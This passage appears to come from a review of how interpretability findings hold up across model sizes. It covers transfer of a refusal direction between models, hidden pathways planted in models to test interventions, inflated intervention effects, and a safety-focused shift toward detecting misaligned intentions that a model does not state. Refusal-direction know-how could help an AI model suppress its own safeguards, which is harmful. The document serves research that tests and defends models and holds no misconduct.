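| Ordinary questions, plus prompts like the tool's from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions, plus prompts of the tool's own kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The result depended mainly on the prompts used to fit the map. A linear map can't translate a direction along which its training data never varied, and mathematics problems don't vary in harmfulness. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions raised recovery of the refusal effect from 54% to 102%. The difference in model size hardly mattered. When the map was fitted with these kinds of prompts, a direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter one, and a direction from the larger model recovered 96% in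 the smaller. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the effect.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism corresponds across models. Their best figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts can learn directly where the target model represents each kind, and the direction it carries over will then be close to the target's own. The same 32 prompts were enough to build a direction in the target that recovered 97%. The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence of a correspondence, because that map was not fitted to the harmful prompts.

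Even perfect transfer would not show that two models share an algorithm. One model might detect harmful requests from particular words, and another from what the user is trying to do. If both represent the result along a direction that later layers use to refuse, a linear map could convert one model's direction into the other's. The two models would still classify a harmless request differently if it contained alarming words. The experiment tests how a model represents and uses a classification, but not how it computes one. Armstrong and colleagues did not test circuits, and they used the correctness and sentiment tools only to read activations, not to change behaviour.

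A failed transfer can also be misleading. In most of the models, the refusal direction worked halfway through the layers. In Qwen2.5-72B, even the model's own direction had no effect there at any strength, but it was fully effective three-quarters of the way through. If the researchers had tested only the halfway point, they might have concluded that the largest model lacked the mechanism.

### Predicting a larger model from a trend

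Researchers can also fit a trend to small models, predict a value for a larger one, and then measure it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a model designed to make its predictions through labelled concepts. They fitted the formula

loss = L + A/P^α + B/D^β

to smaller models, where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the actual loss was 2.72. A straight line on logarithmic axes predicted about 2.25, so the choice of formula made a large difference.

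Loss is weak evidence about mechanisms, but Madsen and colleagues also predicted four measures of how the model uses its concepts, and three of the predictions were close. The fourth measure is how far the model separates labelled concepts from everything else it represents, where lower is better. A formula based on compute predicted 2.16 and one based on parameters and tokens predicted 0.62, but the actual value was 1.55. The second formula had fitted the small models better but had a larger error on the large one, so a good fit to small models doesn't guarantee a good extrapolation.

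Researchers can apply the same test to the parts of a mechanism. In the three smaller Qwen3 models that Gao and Gao studied, the margin in favour of flipped labels was −0.03, 0.14 and 0.35 nats. Extending a straight-line fit against the logarithm of model size gives a prediction of 0.47 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Fitting separate power laws to the effects of the demonstrations and of word meaning gives 0.72. The measured margin was 1.05. Both methods correctly predict that the model favours the flipped labels, but they underestimate the margin.

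If a larger model departs from the trend, researchers have a reason to look for a change in its mechanism. But the mechanism may have changed even in a model that follows the trend, as when networks switched between the clock and pizza algorithms and could still add.

### Descriptions that fit only familiar inputs

Researchers often explain an attention head by simplifying it, for example by keeping only the few dimensions of its activations that vary most. If the simplified head gives the same answers as the original, they take it as a good description. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this approach on two-layer transformers trained to match nested brackets. With four dimensions left in one layer's queries and keys, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost exactly on familiar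 bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by overstating how well the original model generalised. When Friedman and colleagues made the layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring position, the simplified model matched the original on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on more deeply nested brackets.

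Similar gaps appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for precise operations, such as closing brackets and repeating earlier names, than for predicting spaces. Copying is also among the operations that look most stable across model sizes, so checks on familiar prompts may overstate how well a description of it holds.

The description of Chinchilla's answer-letter heads was similarly weak when the letters changed. Researchers comparing model sizes should therefore test their description of a mechanism on inputs they didn't use to develop it. Otherwise, if the description was already too narrow for the small model, they could mistakenly conclude that the mechanism changed in the large one.

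### The right answer through the wrong pathway

An intervention can push a model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, and the model may then reach the expected answer through connections it doesn't normally use for the task. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied this by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but some interventions activated them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

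The risk was high for distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying activations along it from another run produces the desired answer. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", the three more detectable kinds of pathway supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On subject-verb agreement, the share was higher in larger models: at most 7% in GPT-2 small, 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46% to 47% in Pythia-6.9B, and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. So a rising success rate in larger models could come partly from pathways the models don't normally use.

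On the pronoun task, two common measures of whether altered activations look unusual did worse than chance at identifying the false successes. Liu and Chen did better by holding later neurons within their normal ranges and measuring how much of the answer's lead disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

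In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception, in Qwen2.5-7B, was a form of DAS that had to avoid the most obvious directions. In two of the three versions tested, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement depended on such neurons. The low rates elsewhere don't rule out pathways in which each neuron stays within its range, because the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways of that kind.

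### Effects that grow because of the training objective

Copying only the part of an activation that lies along a trained direction can change a model's answer more than copying the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows how this can happen. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up, to a good approximation, to the effect of copying the whole. For example, if copying the whole moves the answer by 2 nats, one direction could move it by 5 while the rest moves it by −3. Training that rewards a larger effect will select such a direction, although in an ordinary run the rest would cancel most of its effect.

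The researchers measured this at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. With its usual training objective, DAS produced a median effect 1.6 to 3.0 times as large as replacing the prompt did, depending on the model. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt, its effect was typically within about 3% of that target.

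The usual DAS effect, measured as a multiple of the effect of replacing the prompt, also grew with model size. It rose by a median of 16% to 29% from the smallest to the largest of three sizes in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families. The largest effect possible with a single direction rose by 24% to 41%, so Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the growth to the networks rather than the search. Larger networks allow a bigger excess, and the training objective favors directions that produce it. A researcher who compared only the trained effects could mistake this growth for a mechanism that gets stronger with size.

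Reporting the effect of copying the whole activation at each model size would expose the problem. The problem doesn't affect the comparison of Qwen3 models, because Gao and Gao disabled whole heads and didn't train any directions.

### How complete an account is realistic?

These tests matter more because researchers can't describe large models completely, and two leading groups have moved away from trying to. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words. A complete account has proved difficult, and the need has become more urgent. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from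 ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire offers a more optimistic working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If this holds more widely, some of what makes large models hard to explain isn't due to size. But knowing what each neuron responds to is only a start on explaining how thousands of them produce an answer.

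For now, checking one specific claim in a large model is more realistic than explaining the whole model.

### A protocol for one claim

One example is the claim that reader heads, which copy labels from demonstrations of the same class, make base models follow flipped labels. As before, R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and P is the part that follows word meaning. The thresholds here are illustrative.

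1. **Decide what would count against the claim.** Disabling the readers should lower R by at least half. Disabling as many random heads from the same layers should lower it by less than a tenth.
2. **Start at about 1 billion parameters.** Find the readers with one set of prompts and measure their effect with another. Run the same search on a copy with random weights.
3. **Repeat at three or more larger sizes in the same family.** Search from scratch each time, and write down predictions for R and P before measuring them.
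4. **Use new inputs.** Include longer prompts, unfamiliar subjects and tasks with three labels.
5. **Check the interventions.** Copy or disable whole head outputs instead of training directions, and see whether later neurons stay within their normal ranges.
6. **Test the largest open model available.** Use gradients to shortlist heads, then disable the shortlisted ones directly. If the model comes from another family, test a small member of that family too.

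| Result in the largest model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The readers pass, and R and P are close to the predictions | The mechanism carried over, at least for these inputs |
| The readers pass, but R and P are far from the predictions | Reweighting |
| R is large, but disabling the readers hardly lowers it | Replacement, or backup heads |
| Disabling the readers lowers R by much less than in smaller models, but not to zero effect | Another part may contribute |
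| The readers pass only on familiar prompts | The description was too narrow |

To tell replacement heads from backup heads, researchers can disable the readers, look for heads whose effect has increased, and then disable those too. If R collapses, it probably still depended on the readers in the intact model.
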